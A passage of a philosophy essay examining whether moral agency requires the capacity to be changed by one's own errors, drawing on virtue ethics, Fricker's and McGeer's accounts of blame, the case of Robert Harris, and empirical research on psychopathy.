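Many modern virtue ethicists set aside Aristotle's classification of bad people but keep his comparison between becoming good and learning a craft. Annas thinks we can't understand what a virtue is without understanding how people learn it, so studying virtuous adults isn't enough. Her book *Intelligent Virtue* develops the comparison with skill. According to its review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she holds that virtues and expert skills share two features, "the need to learn" and "the drive to aspire".

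A student nurse who copies her teacher's manner with patients, without wondering why it works, has only learned a routine. Adams (2015) explains that Annas thinks a learner must come to understand the virtue she is learning and must want to learn it. Liu (2026), who builds on Annas, goes further and argues that a learner must undergo a significant transformation before she can grasp what virtue is. If Liu is right, beginners don't fully know what they are aiming at and will probably make many mistakes.

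Annas's comparison leaves open how a learner should feel about these mistakes. Stuart Dreyfus, an applied mathematician, and his brother Hubert, a philosopher, had a definite view about this for skills. *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus 2004) describes how a learner moves from novice to expert. A novice follows simple rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed. An advanced beginner also notices things that rules can't easily capture, such as the sound of a straining engine. At the third stage, competence, the learner has too much to attend to, so she has to choose a plan and ignore whatever doesn't bear on it. At the fourth, proficiency, she sees what matters without choosing a plan, and at the fifth, expertise, she also sees what to do about it.

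Mistakes begin to hurt when a learner becomes competent. A novice who fails can blame the rules his teacher gave him, but a competent learner chose the plan herself, so she feels responsible for the result. A chess player at this stage feels his blunders "in the pit of the stomach". The Dreyfus brothers think learners have to accept this discomfort to advance, and that those who retreat to rules never get beyond competence. The learner needs to take responsibility for her choices and go over them in her mind until they sink in. Enthusiasm and the fear of looking foolish are not enough.

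The brothers give surgeons similar advice. *Education Theory Made Practical*, on the ICE Blog, summarises their view as being that people avoid errors best by confronting mistakes when they happen, not by building rules to prevent them. The nurse's "always record the dose you actually gave" is the kind of rule they warn against. But confronting mistakes can also go badly. Rousse and Dreyfus (2021), in *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition*, say that a mentor is especially important around this stage, to help the learner cope with frustration and feeling overwhelmed.

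Dreyfus cites Patricia Benner's research on nurses as evidence. He reports that she found trainees stop developing, and eventually burn out, unless they stay emotionally involved and accept both the joy of doing the job well and the remorse of mistakes. "In the cases of nurses at least", he writes, resisting involvement leads to stagnation, then boredom and regression.

*Using the Dreyfus Model of Skill Acquisition* (Benner, 2004) describes three studies over 21 years, based on interviews with nurses of varying experience and reported skill. A later study in this line of research, *From beginner to expert* (1992), used data from 105 nurses in the adult, children's and newborn intensive care units of eight hospitals. The nurses met in groups and told stories from their practice. The researchers also observed some of them closely at work and interviewed them about their lives. The researchers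 distinguished four levels of practice, from advanced beginner to expert.

Interviews like these are a good way to find out what becoming a skilled nurse is like, but a poor way to find out what causes it. The researchers set out to explain the Dreyfus model further in the setting of intensive care, so they used the model to interpret the nurses' stories and did not test it against a rival. Improving may also make nurses care more about their mistakes, rather than the other way round. Separating these possibilities would require measuring how a large group of beginners respond to their mistakes and then following them for years, including those who leave nursing.

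Even if the finding is correct, it is only about clinical skill. Dreyfus uses "remorse" for what a driver or a chess player might feel after a bad choice, but a chess player who loses his queen hasn't wronged anyone. Aristotle also says that skill and virtue are judged differently. We judge a carpenter by her tables, but an honest act isn't done honestly unless the person does it for the right reason. A nurse could worry for weeks about a botched injection, become very good at giving injections, and still lie about the ones that went wrong. Caring about mistakes probably also helps people become more honest, but only if they care about having lied.

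### Confucius on correcting faults

The Greek idea that good people are those who deal well with their faults is also prominent in the *Analects*, the collection of Confucius's sayings and conversations that his followers compiled. In one passage (1.8), Confucius says that you should not be afraid to correct your mistakes. In another (15.30), he says that the real fault is to have a fault and not correct it.

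He seems to mean that lapses are normal, and that a person's failure to correct them shows more about her than the lapses do. He must still think the original act was wrong, since otherwise there would be nothing to correct. If the nurse had told the doctor about the overdose an hour later, we would think much better of her than we do, although she would have given the same injection and written the same false entry.

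The third saying (6.3) is about Yan Hui, Confucius's favourite student. When a duke asks Confucius which of his students loves learning, he names Yan Hui, who did not take out his anger on people who hadn't caused it and did not make the same mistake twice. He adds that Yan Hui unfortunately died young and that there is now nobody like him. Confucius offers this conduct as evidence of a love of *learning*, even though Yan Hui made mistakes, as everybody does.

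Confucius comes closer than Aristotle to treating the correction of faults as a mark of good character. Aristotle thinks that the good man has, so to speak, no regrets, and that mature people shouldn't need shame. Confucius admires his student Yan Hui partly for not repeating his mistakes. But he also thinks Yan Hui was exceptional, and he still teaches and criticises the students who do repeat theirs.

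### From a usual route to a necessary condition

These writers make a good case that people commonly become virtuous by making mistakes, provided they recognise the mistakes and care about them. Curzer's stages depend on such mistakes, the Dreyfus brothers make a similar claim about skill, and the idea fits what most people remember of growing up. Does this claim support the change condition?

The most promising argument from virtue ethics starts from Annas's point that we can't understand virtue apart from how people learn it. A virtue ethicist could say that a being that had never learned to be good, and couldn't, might do what honest people do but would not be honest. On this view, a robot whose makers had built perfect manners into it would have no virtues, however well it behaved.

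Even if this is right, it concerns virtue, and most moral agents aren't virtuous. Aristotle's weak person does wrong, knows it and regrets it long before she becomes good, if she ever does. She must already be a moral agent for her error to teach her anything. A student nurse who is ashamed of a lie has grasped that the patient was entitled to the truth and that she could have told it. Otherwise her shame would only be fear of being caught. So Curzer's learners regret their errors because they are already moral agents, and they become better ones through that regret.

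The argument also requires that the learning come from the learner's own wrongs, but virtue ethicists mention several other ways to learn. Burnyeat's learner comes to love good acts by doing them. Connor got his one good wish from his hosts. Aristotle says in *Book 7* that virtue, "either natural or produced by habituation", teaches people the right starting point for action. A being that could learn in all these ways but not from its own wrongs would be strange and would probably turn out worse than most of us, but nothing in these accounts of virtue shows that it couldn't do wrong.

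A defender of the change condition might make a weaker claim, that a moral agent must have been changeable at some time. Aristotle gives this some support. He thinks it is fair to blame unjust people who can no longer be otherwise, because at the beginning they could have avoided becoming unjust, just as someone who has thrown a stone can't call it back but could have chosen not to throw it. This justifies blaming Igor only if he once had a real chance to become someone else, which is doubtful if he never met with anything better. It also leaves us without an answer about a being that was cruel from the first moment of its existence and understood what it was doing to its victims, but never had a chance to become otherwise.

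## Blame as a means of moral change

Burnyeat's learner and Solis's Connor improve over months or years. Some philosophers have studied a much shorter process, in which one person tells another that she has done wrong and she comes to see it. They think this is the main good that blame does, and at least one of them thinks that being open to such change is what makes someone responsible. If that is right, responsibility and the capacity to be morally changed by error are linked, and an argument for requiring one may also support requiring the other.

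### Fricker on blaming people to their faces

Suppose your neighbours promised to look after your dog while you were away for a weekend, but never walked him. In *What's the Point of Blame?* (2014), Fricker uses this example to ask what you are doing when you tell them off. You want to do more than inform them that they let you down, and you would hardly be satisfied if they felt sorry only because you now refused to water their plants. Fricker thinks the point of such blame is to make wrongdoers feel remorse, which she, like Gaita, regards as a painful way of understanding what one has done. If you succeed, you and your neighbours will both recognise that they wronged you, you as the person wronged and they as the people who did it.

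The person accused can also change the accuser's mind. If a woman accuses her closest friend of disloyalty, he might reply that he is entitled to his own opinions, and she might decide that she made too much of it. Fricker counts this as progress too, because they now agree more closely about what he did. She admits that many quarrels don't end so well, but as evidence that confrontation can work, she cites research by Alexander Czopp and colleagues in which some people accused of racism felt bad and corrected their behaviour. If accusations turned out mostly to make people resentful, she says, it would be better to tell the neighbours how their conduct affected you without accusing them.

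Fricker doesn't claim that all blame is like this. Two friends listening to the news might disagree about whether to blame the managers or the union for a strike by French lorry drivers, without being upset or hoping to make anyone sorry. She thinks this kind of blame derives from the face-to-face kind. The friend who blames the managers is making a complaint on the drivers' behalf that they could make themselves, and is trying to get the other friend to agree. Fricker calls face-to-face blame a paradigm, and she explains blame by starting from a paradigm because a practice can have basic features that some instances of it lack.

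In the 2025 lecture draft *Minimalist Blame*, Fricker also defines blaming someone as judging, in an accusing way, that they are at fault. A passenger who notices that a man hasn't given his seat to someone who needs it has judged him to be at fault, but she doesn't blame him unless she also accuses him, aloud or in her head. Fricker used to think that blaming someone to their face required some feeling, to get their attention. She now thinks that an accusation stings enough without it. So on her present view, good blame aims at remorse, but blame can exist without causing remorse, or even being expressed.

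She adds that this kind of blame doesn't depend on basic desert, because remorse, though painful, is only seeing what one has done, and isn't a harm that the blamer does to the wrongdoer. This would suit Pereboom, who wants to keep blame without desert, but the argument may be hasty. People sometimes harm each other by telling the truth, and Gaita's remorseful murderer might never recover from understanding his crime.

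### Proleptic blame

The weak-willed nurse needs little persuading to feel remorse, but the nurse who learned that it is kinder to hide harmless errors sees nothing wrong with what she did. Fricker develops an idea of Bernard Williams's to explain how blame could change her mind. Blame is *proleptic* when it treats a person as if she recognised a reason that she doesn't yet recognise, and so helps her to recognise it.

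Suppose the doctor finds out and asks the nurse, "How could you let me treat him without knowing what was in his blood?" He speaks as if she knew that he needed the truth. She hadn't thought of it that way, but she wants to be a nurse he respects, so his anger troubles her and she goes over what happened. She realises that if the man had stopped breathing, the doctor would have looked for the wrong cause. She now sees a reason to be honest that she hadn't seen before, partly because the doctor spoke as if she already saw it. As Fricker puts it in *Featured Philosop-her* (2016), treating someone as if she recognised a moral reason "can bring it about that she really does".

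Fricker's fullest example comes from Jane Austen's *Emma*. At a picnic, Emma makes a joke at the expense of Miss Bates, a poor and talkative family friend. Mr Knightley asks her afterwards how she could be so unfeeling. Emma blushes but tries to laugh it off, saying that it wasn't so bad and that Miss Bates probably didn't understand. Knightley tells her that Miss Bates understood perfectly. He grants that Miss Bates can be ridiculous, but says he would object less to the joke if she were rich. By the end, Emma asks herself how she could have been so cruel. Fricker points out that this question presupposes that Emma is capable of better, as Knightley's reproaches did.

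Proleptic blame only works on people who care what the blamer thinks of them. A nurse who values only her job might feel nothing but alarm when the doctor blames her. The same dependence makes proleptic blame dangerous. A parent who calls a child hateful after a passing fit of hatred for his little sister may help to make the hatred permanent. Fricker also imagines a fundamentalist father who blames his daughter for wanting an education. If she cares about his opinion, she may come to see her ambition as a fault. He will then have changed what she regards as a reason, much as the doctor did with the nurse, so blame's success in changing someone doesn't show that the blamer was right.

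### McGeer and Vargas on improving agency

Fricker describes what blame can do. In *Scaffolding Agency*, McGeer (2018) goes further and explains responsibility itself in terms of the ability to learn from other people's reactions.

She starts from a difficulty for theories such as Fischer and Ravizza's, on which responsible people can recognise and respond to reasons. Philosophers often think of this ability as like the fragility of a glass. A fragile glass has a structure that makes it break in most falls, though now and then one survives by luck. Similarly, the nurse usually responds to reasons for honesty, so we have to explain why she didn't this time. If it was mere chance, she seems unlucky, not guilty. If it was cowardice, we can ask whether she was able to overcome it. If she wasn't, it seems unfair to blame her. If she was, we have to ask why she didn't use that ability, which raises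 the same problem again.

McGeer compares responsiveness to reasons to a skill. She thinks the mistake is to treat it as a fixed property that a person has at an instant. Gilbert Ryle wrote that someone exercising a skill modifies each performance in the light of earlier ones, instead of repeating them out of habit: "The agent is still learning." Skills come in degrees and fade without practice, as people find when they try to speak a language they knew as children. They also need feedback, which a marksman can get by looking at the target. But people work out together how they ought to treat one another, and keep revising it, so someone who wants to get better at treating others as she should has to learn from how they react to her.

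Resentment, gratitude and forgiveness are among these reactions. Suppose the patient learns of the lie and resents it. The nurse admits that she wronged him, feels remorse, and resolves to be honest in future. He forgives her, which makes her more confident that she can be honest. Or she may protest that he has misunderstood what happened, and then they have to work out which of them should reconsider. Either way, at least one of them should end up better at recognising moral reasons. McGeer calls this support "scaffolding". She argues that an agent needs only to be susceptible to this scaffolding to be responsible, provided that the agent experiences other people's reactions as moral criticism.

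So the nurse can be responsible even if she couldn't respond to the reasons for honesty when she picked up the pen, as long as others could make her sensitive to such reasons, partly by blaming her afterwards. McGeer interprets the patient's "you could have done otherwise" as urging the nurse to do better and telling her that she can. On this account, every responsible agent can be changed morally by what others say about its wrongs, because that capacity is what makes it responsible.

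This explains well why people blame each other, but it is less convincing about what the patient means. Presumably he means that the nurse could have told someone *then*, while he was lying there, and the fact that she can learn to be honest by next year doesn't answer him. McGeer accepts that she has changed the question. She asks whether the nurse deserves the feedback she needs to improve, rather than whether the nurse's act made her deserve to suffer, and argues that withholding that feedback would be disrespectful. But a two-year-old who bites his brother deserves that kind of feedback too. McGeer can say that responsibility comes in degrees and that the child has very little of it, though on her view it isn't obvious why he should have less than an adult who learns more slowly.

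In *Building Better Beings* (2013), Manuel Vargas also connects blame with improvement, but he uses the connection to justify blame. He argues that our practice of holding one another responsible is justified because, over time, it makes people better at recognising moral considerations and acting on them. Since this justifies the practice as a whole, a single act of blame may be proper even if it improves nobody, just as a referee may be right to award a penalty that teaches the player nothing.

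Vargas also believes that people's responsiveness to reasons depends on their circumstances more than most theorists admit, a view McGeer reports with approval. The nurse might be able to respond to the reasons for honesty at the start of a shift but not after fourteen hours on her feet. For Vargas, this bears on whether she was a responsible agent in that situation. His view supports the change condition less than McGeer's does, because a practice could improve most people while including a few whom it could never improve.

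### Macnamara's argument from communication

Macnamara, in *Blame, Communication, and Morally Responsible Agency*, defends an argument that Watson, Shoemaker and Stephen Darwall have also used in various forms:

1. A morally responsible agent is someone who is eligible to be blamed.
2. Blame, in the form of resentment or indignation, is a message to the wrongdoer.
3. Someone is eligible to receive a message of a certain kind only if she is able to respond to it in the way that such messages call for.
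4. The response that blame calls for is to feel guilty, and to show it by apologising and making amends.
5. Only someone who can appreciate the moral significance of what she did can respond like that.

Responsible agents must therefore be able to appreciate moral significance. An innocent adult is eligible for blame without deserving it, just as someone can be qualified for a job without getting it.

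T. M. Scanlon's objection to the second step is that resentment is a private feeling, which people often keep to themselves. Macnamara answers that something can be a message before anyone sends it, as a "No Trespassing" sign is while it is still in the owner's garage. She thinks resentment is like the sign because its function is to produce guilt, in the sense that a heart's function is to pump blood. New hearts exist partly because earlier hearts pumped blood and so helped animals survive and reproduce. She argues that resentment persists for a similar reason. People show it in their faces, and wrongdoers who see it often feel guilty and repair the relationship. These repairs hold communities together, and communities teach people the concern for morality that resentment requires.

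That is a long chain, and Macnamara admits that she has no direct evidence for the link between resentful faces and guilt. She relies on everyday experience and on studies of simpler emotions. These show that a distressed face often evokes sympathy, which supports her case, but also that an angry face evokes fear, which somewhat weakens it. If resentment has survived because it frightens people into behaving, its function may be to produce fear, and a being could respond to it without any moral understanding.

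### Joining the two conditions

Fricker, McGeer and Macnamara between them supply the materials for an argument that connects responsibility with moral change:

1. A being is capable of accountability only if it can be a fitting target of blame.
2. A being can be a fitting target of blame only if it can take blame up.
3. To take up blame for a wrong is to be changed morally by having done it.

If all three premises are true, anything that can be accountable can be changed morally by its own errors. If every moral agent must also be capable of accountability, the change condition is true. But someone who thinks that moral agents need only be answerable, or that an elephant like Grace is a moral agent, could accept the premises and still reject the change condition.

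The first premise is close to a definition of accountability, but both premises depend on what "blame" means. In Nailer's sense, to blame someone is just to judge that he is bad, and on Fricker's definition one can blame someone in silence. The target of such blame doesn't have to act on it or even know about it, so it is hard to see why he would need to be able to take it up. The second premise can be true only if "blame" means something that one person addresses to another, and the word must mean the same in the first premise.

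Even then, the second premise is the most disputed of the three. Talbert gives the example of prisoners in Nazi concentration camps who condemned the men murdering them. They had almost no hope of moving hardened executioners, but their condemnation wasn't misplaced. Talbert concludes that blame can also be fitting when its target lacks the capacity to respond. Macnamara replies that he is conflating people who won't respond with people who can't. Watson, who is thinking of psychopaths, observes that Nazis and white supremacists do occasionally repent, because they have kept some moral concern, if only for a few people, and it can grow. Someone with no such concern has nothing to develop. Macnamara compares blaming him to promising a donkey a carrot. The promise fails even if the donkey gets the carrot, because no one can make a promise to a donkey.

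McGeer agrees that a fitting target of blame must have the capacity to respond but need not use it. She adds that we should want good evidence of a psychological disorder before deciding that someone lacks this capacity.

The distinction between "won't" and "can't" is a good answer to Talbert's example, but the donkey example gives Macnamara's argument less support than it needs, because a donkey doesn't understand promises. A man might understand an accusation, and be able to dispute it or explain why he acted as he did, but be unable to feel guilty. He is less like the donkey than like a bankrupt who can't pay a bill but is still the right person to send it to. Macnamara grants in a footnote that critics might challenge her claim about what response resentment calls for. If it calls only for an answer, this man can respond to it without feeling guilty.

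People also blame the dead, who can't respond to anything. Macnamara says that the dead aren't eligible for blame, but that blaming them can still be accurate about the ill will they showed when they were alive. McGeer suggests that blaming them has secondary uses, such as showing the living what we won't tolerate. Smith similarly says that people who blame the slaveholders of the American South today want the moral community to keep acknowledging what the slaveholders did. These explanations are plausible, and the slaveholders could presumably respond to blame when they were alive, so they aren't counterexamples to the premise. But Macnamara's explanation implies that if blaming a dead man can be appropriate in one way because it is accurate about his ill will, then blaming a living man who can't feel guilt can be appropriate in the same way.

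Blaming him might still be pointless, and Fricker thinks that a style of blame that isn't even aimed at shared understanding does no good. But a response can be fitting even if it is useless, as grief for a friend is fitting although it does the friend no good. And Fricker's account can't establish that blame is fitting *only* where the target can take it up, because she offers a paradigm that some instances of blame don't match.

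The third premise depends on what taking up blame involves. For Macnamara it involves guilt, apology and amends, none of which guarantees a moral change. The weak-willed nurse may feel dreadful when the doctor confronts her, apologise to the man, and then lie again the next time she panics. Fricker might say that remorse at least gives her a fuller sense of what she did to him. That will often be true, but we can imagine someone who fully understood the wrong all along, always feels guilty afterwards, and is incapable of improving.

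Besides feeling guilt, McGeer's ideal wrongdoer resolves to do better and becomes more sensitive to moral reasons, which is a moral change. But if taking up blame requires all that, the second premise becomes much harder to believe, because someone who could feel guilty and apologise, but could never improve, would surely still be a fitting target of blame. The argument works only if "taking up blame" has one meaning on which both premises are true, and neither Macnamara's meaning nor McGeer's makes both true.

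### Alignment without remorse

Tierney's *Expanding Moral Understanding* (2019), a reply to Fricker, argues that she should adopt a broader view of moral understanding and stop tying the alignment of people's moral understandings to remorse. The nurse who thought hiding harmless errors was kind might agree with everything the doctor says, come to understand the lie as he does, and record every dose truthfully from then on, without feeling remorse.

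In *What's the Point of Blame?*, Fricker is flexible about which emotion a wrongdoer feels, and says that if shame can carry the same understanding as remorse, so much the better. She would probably add that a nurse who feels nothing can't fully appreciate what she did to the man. That may be true, but the nurse's understanding has clearly improved, and a change in moral understanding is a moral change whether or not it is painful. If Tierney is right, the change condition is easier to satisfy than Gaita or Sparrow would allow, and a zombie nurse, who has no feelings, might meet it.

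### Moral change or conditioning

A dog that stops stealing food because its owner shouts has changed, but not morally. Gogoshin (2023), in *A Challenge for the Scaffolding View of Responsibility*, raises a similar worry about McGeer's view, that people susceptible to blame may learn to do the right things for the wrong reasons. The nurse might become scrupulously honest only because she can't bear the doctor's disapproval.

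McGeer partly answers this by requiring that agents experience blame as moral criticism. The nurse has to hear that she did something wrong, and she can argue back, which the dog can't. But someone can hear blame as moral criticism and give in to it only for approval. *Scaffolding Bad Moral Agents (2025)* describes how street gangs and online incel communities can undermine their members' sensitivity to moral reasons. A boy whose gang blames him for refusing to beat someone up may hear this as moral criticism, a charge of disloyalty, and feel ashamed. He is susceptible to other people's reactions in much the way McGeer describes, but this susceptibility is making him morally worse.

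The worry applies to proleptic blame as well, since it begins with the wrongdoer's desire for the blamer's respect. But the wrongdoer's motivation need not stay that way. The nurse started to think about her lie because she minded the doctor's anger, but she discovered a fact about the patient, and she could go on caring about it after the doctor had left the hospital. A test like Maimonides's could show whether she does, if nobody she wanted to impress was likely to hear what she did. Emma's case is harder to judge. She calls on Miss Bates the next morning and is sincerely sorry, but Austen mentions that she wouldn't mind if Mr Knightley saw her there.

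## Test cases: perfect beings, the incorrigible, psychopaths and corporations

Neither the way people acquire virtue nor the way they blame one another shows that a moral agent's errors must be able to change it. A more direct argument starts from what it takes to recognise a reason:

1. A moral agent can recognise moral reasons.
2. Whoever can recognise a reason can recognise having failed to act on it.
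3. Recognising the failure can alter what one values or does.

If these premises are true, any moral agent's own errors can change it.

The first premise is close to the definition of a moral agent, though someone who thinks the elephant Grace acted for a moral reason will say that she responded to it without recognising it as a reason. The second premise is plausible because applying a reason to oneself seems to take no extra moral ability. If the nurse can see that today's doctor needs the truth, she can see that yesterday's doctor needed it too, provided she remembers what she did. Henry Molaison, who could not form lasting memories after brain surgery in 1953, could presumably notice that he had just been rude to someone, but not that he had been rude a week ago. So the premise is safe only if it requires agents to be able to recognise just some of their failures, and only briefly.

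The third premise is more doubtful, since the weak-willed nurse may be sorry for her lie and still lie again the next time she panics. Suppose an illness returns her character every night to what it was the day before. When she thinks about her lie, she is appalled, phones the doctor and apologises to the patient. The next morning she remembers all this, but she understands no more about honesty than before and is just as likely to panic. No error can improve her character, but she still seems to be a moral agent, because recognising her error changed what she did that evening, and for a moral reason.

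### Beings that cannot do wrong

Classical theists such as Anselm and Aquinas hold that God is perfectly good and cannot do wrong. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant describes a similar being, a "holy will" that always wills what morality requires. Nothing tempts it to do otherwise, so there is no point in telling it what it ought to do. If such a being exists, it does good for good reasons but never makes a moral error, so it is never changed by one.

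A perfect being may not be a moral agent. Brian Davies, a philosopher of religion, argues that God isn't one, because God has no duties. And if a moral agent is a being whose acts can be right or wrong, it is unclear whether a being whose acts can only be right qualifies. But believers who thank God for keeping a promise presumably think that he acted rightly, so we can still ask whether he could meet the condition that a moral agent can be changed morally by error.

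A defender of the condition might say that God has the capacity to change because he would change if he did wrong, although he never will, just as a vase locked in a padded safe is still fragile. God knows what makes an act wrong and hates wrongdoing in others, so he has what he would need to recognise an error of his own and turn away from it.

But the safe isn't part of the vase, whereas God's own knowledge and goodness keep him from doing wrong. To imagine him doing wrong, we have to take away some of that knowledge or goodness, and then we can't say whether he would have enough left to repent. On the standard theory of such conditionals, developed by Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, anything follows from an impossible supposition, so "If God did wrong, he would be delighted" is just as true as "If God did wrong, he would repent".

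Daniel Nolan rejects this theory because we can reason sensibly about some impossibilities. If Thomas Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, he says, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared. That seems right, but the children's indifference has nothing to do with geometry, whereas God's repentance would depend on the qualities the supposition removes. Classical theists also believe that God can't change in any way, so on their view an error couldn't improve God even if he made one.

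It seems better to admit that a perfect being fails the change condition, and to limit the condition to moral agents that can do wrong. This exception is principled, because the argument is about recognising failures and a perfect being has none to recognise. The condition would still apply to even the most saintly human being, since she could do wrong. But it would then be, at most, a requirement for fallible moral agents rather than an account of moral agency itself.

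### People who seem beyond reform

In July 1978 Robert Harris, who wanted a car for a bank robbery, drove off with two sixteen-year-old boys who had been eating lunch in a San Diego car park. He shot them both and later ate what was left of their hamburgers. Watson discusses him in "Responsibility and the Limits of Evil" (1987), drawing on newspaper interviews with people who knew him. Other prisoners on death row disliked Harris so much that they planned to celebrate his execution. But he had an extremely violent childhood, and his sister remembered him as an affectionate little boy. Watson is unsure how to combine the outrage and pity that these facts produce. He thinks Harris understood morality and had turned against it.

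People don't excuse a man like Harris for learning nothing from his crimes. If anything, they blame him more. But the change condition implies that a man who couldn't be changed by his own wrongdoing isn't a moral agent, and so can't do wrong. Defenders of the condition can avoid this result by saying that he has the capacity to change but doesn't use it.

It is often plausible that someone who seems incorrigible can still be changed morally by his errors. Witnesses to Robert Harris's execution in 1992 reported that he looked at the father of one of the boys he had murdered and mouthed "I'm sorry". We can't know what he felt, but the report should make anyone who thought he was incapable of remorse less sure. Still, those who think moral agency requires this capacity can't assume that everyone has it, because then nothing could count against the requirement. They need some sign of it, for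 example that a man is sorry when he hurts his own children.

Other people may have had the capacity to be changed morally by error and lost it. Suppose an interrogator felt sick when he tortured his first prisoner and taught himself to stop minding. Twenty years later, he is so hardened that nothing cruel he does could make him less cruel. He still sees a prisoner's pain as a reason to stop, and occasionally, when he is in no hurry, he stops because of it. So he seems able to act for moral reasons, whether or not he feels regret. If a moral agent must be able to become better through its errors, he stopped being a moral agent at some point and did no wrong to the prisoners he tortured after that. It is very hard to believe that he could become exempt from morality by becoming bad enough.

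A defender could reply, as Aristotle does about unjust people, that an incorrigible person is still responsible because he chose to become what he is. Philosophers call this "tracing", and often illustrate it with a drunk driver who can't control his car but could have refused the drinks. In "The Trouble with Tracing" (2005), Vargas objects that people usually can't foresee what their choices will make of them. His example is Jeff, who decides as a teenager to become a jerk because the jerks at his school are popular with girls. He succeeds, and years later, as a manager, he is needlessly rude when he lays off some employees. At fifteen he could hardly have foreseen that his decision would lead him to treat employees this way.

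The interrogator probably had a better idea of where he was heading, but tracing his blame back to earlier conduct misdescribes his case too. We blame the drunk driver for drinking because he doesn't decide to hit anyone, whereas the interrogator decides every morning what to do to his prisoners, and we blame him for that as well as for hardening himself twenty years ago.

The change condition is therefore false if it means that a moral agent's errors must always be able to improve its character. But the interrogator can still notice what he is doing halfway through a session and stop, so a weaker version might be true.

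### Whether psychopaths learn from punishment

Many people think that psychopaths, unlike the imaginary interrogator, are real examples of wrongdoers who can't learn. The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley popularised the idea of psychopathy in 1941, but most researchers in his lifetime either doubted it or couldn't agree on a definition (The Marshall Project, 2025). Researchers now usually measure it with the psychologist Robert Hare's checklist, which covers traits such as superficial charm, dishonesty, impulsiveness, and a lack of empathy and guilt. Pauli and Lockwood (2022), in *The computational psychiatry of antisocial behaviour and psychopathy*, note that the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual doesn't list psychopathy as a disorder, and that researchers increasingly treat it as a matter of degree.

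Newman and Kosson (1986), in *Passive Avoidance Learning in Psychopathic and Nonpsychopathic Offenders*, studied sixty white male prisoners who had to learn which items on a computer to respond to. In one version of the task, they won money for responding to the right items and lost money for responding to the wrong ones. The psychopaths responded to more of the wrong items than the other prisoners. In the other version, the men could only lose money, and the psychopaths did as well as the others. So the psychopaths could learn from punishment, but apparently less well when they were also pursuing a reward.

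Later results have been mixed. *Cool and Hot Executive Function Impairments in Violent Offenders* reports a 2013 comparison between non-offenders and violent men with antisocial personality disorder, some of whom were also psychopaths. The men made fewer errors as the task went on. The offenders with and without psychopathy both tended to make more errors than the non-offenders, but the difference just missed statistical significance (p = .06). Other researchers have found no difference between psychopathic men and controls, and psychologists who gave a similar task to white women in prison didn't find the usual deficit among the psychopaths.

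Newman and Kosson's result helped inspire a more general hypothesis, that psychopaths find it hard to adjust their behaviour once they are set on something. Smith and Lilienfeld (2015), in *The Response Modulation Hypothesis of Psychopathy*, combined 94 samples totalling 7,340 people and found a correlation of .20 between psychopathy and this difficulty, so differences in psychopathy account for about 4 per cent of the differences in performance. They also found signs of publication bias, which would make the true figure smaller, though other researchers have criticised their analysis. The link with poor self-restraint may be weaker still. *Psychopathy and response inhibition*, which combines 17 studies of tasks that require people to hold back a response, puts the correlation at about .14.

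More recent studies try to measure learning itself by fitting a simple equation to people's choices:

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (outcome − old expectation)

The learning rate is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a surprise changes what someone expects. If a woman expects to neither win nor lose money by pressing a button, and then loses £10, she will expect to lose £5 next time if her learning rate is 0.5, but £1 if it is 0.1. Pauli and Lockwood describe a study of Japanese undergraduates in which those with high psychopathy scores learned less than others from avoiding punishment. In a follow-up, this was true only of students with few antisocial traits. In another study, older adults with more psychopathic traits were slower to learn which choices benefited someone else, but younger adults weren't. Most of the participants in these studies were far from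 being psychopaths.

Psychologists have also tested whether psychopaths feel regret. ScienceBlog reports that Arielle Baskin-Sommers, Joshua Buckholtz and a colleague gave gambles to 62 men, some of whom learned that they would have made money by choosing differently. *Psychopathic individuals exhibit but do not avoid regret during counterfactual decision making* reports that men with high psychopathy scores felt at least as bad about this as the others. But when choosing, they didn't use the information they had to avoid regret, which Harvard Gazette's *A revised portrait of psychopaths* (2017) describes as almost "a blindness to future regret". The men who were worst at using this information had been in prison more often.

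This is the most suggestive of these findings, because it separates feeling bad about a choice from choosing better. But it concerns regret over lost money, not remorse. Baskin-Sommers herself draws this distinction in Neuroscience News' *Psychopaths Can Regret Bad Decisions, But Don’t Learn From Them*. A man might do badly at all these tasks and still change his life after injuring his brother, or do very well at them and care about no one.

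Recent research doesn't support pessimism about treating psychopaths. Larsen (2019), in *Psychopathy Treatment and the Stigma of Yesterday's Research*, writes that psychiatrists have mostly regarded them as immune to treatment. A follow-up of a Canadian hospital programme, after an average of ten and a half years, found that psychopaths who had taken part committed more violent crimes than similar men who had mostly gone to prison instead. But the programme left patients largely to treat one another and gave some of them LSD, so its failure is poor evidence that nothing could reform psychopaths.

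### Whether psychopaths know right from wrong

A psychopath who couldn't recognise moral reasons would fail the argument's first premise, so psychological research on moral judgement is relevant here. Most three-year-olds can distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. They say that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that pulling someone's hair is wrong whatever the teacher says. In 1995 James Blair gave a test of this kind to ten psychopaths and ten other patients in English secure hospitals. The psychopaths didn't reliably make the distinction. Surprisingly, they tended to treat every rule as a moral one, saying that breaking it would be wrong whoever permitted it.

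One explanation is that people without empathy can't see what is special about rules against hurting others. Another is that patients who hope for release have good reason to condemn everything. Aharoni and colleagues (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, used a forced-choice version of the test to reduce this incentive. Among 109 prisoners, total psychopathy scores didn't predict performance, although IQ and some parts of the psychopathy score helped to explain it. Levy replies in *Psychopaths and blame* that the part concerned with emotion did predict worse performance, and criticises the forced-choice format. He has a point about emotion, since philosophers who exempt psychopaths usually cite their lack of empathy and guilt, not their impulsiveness.

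Even so, the overall differences are small. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies of 4,376 people. Those with more psychopathic traits were slightly more willing to sacrifice one person to save several (correlation of .16) and slightly less inclined to reason from general principles (.10). A smaller group of studies suggests that they also give different weights to moral concerns such as harm and fairness. According to Marshall and colleagues, Maaike Cima's team found no difference on sacrificial dilemmas and concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care.

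Philosophers disagree about whether that would be enough to make them responsible. Watson, Wallace and Shoemaker think it wouldn't. In Macnamara's terms, they hold that responsibility requires moral competence (the ability to appreciate why moral considerations matter) and that psychopaths lack it. Wallace emphasises the power to grasp moral reasons and use them to control one's behaviour, while Shoemaker emphasises empathy.

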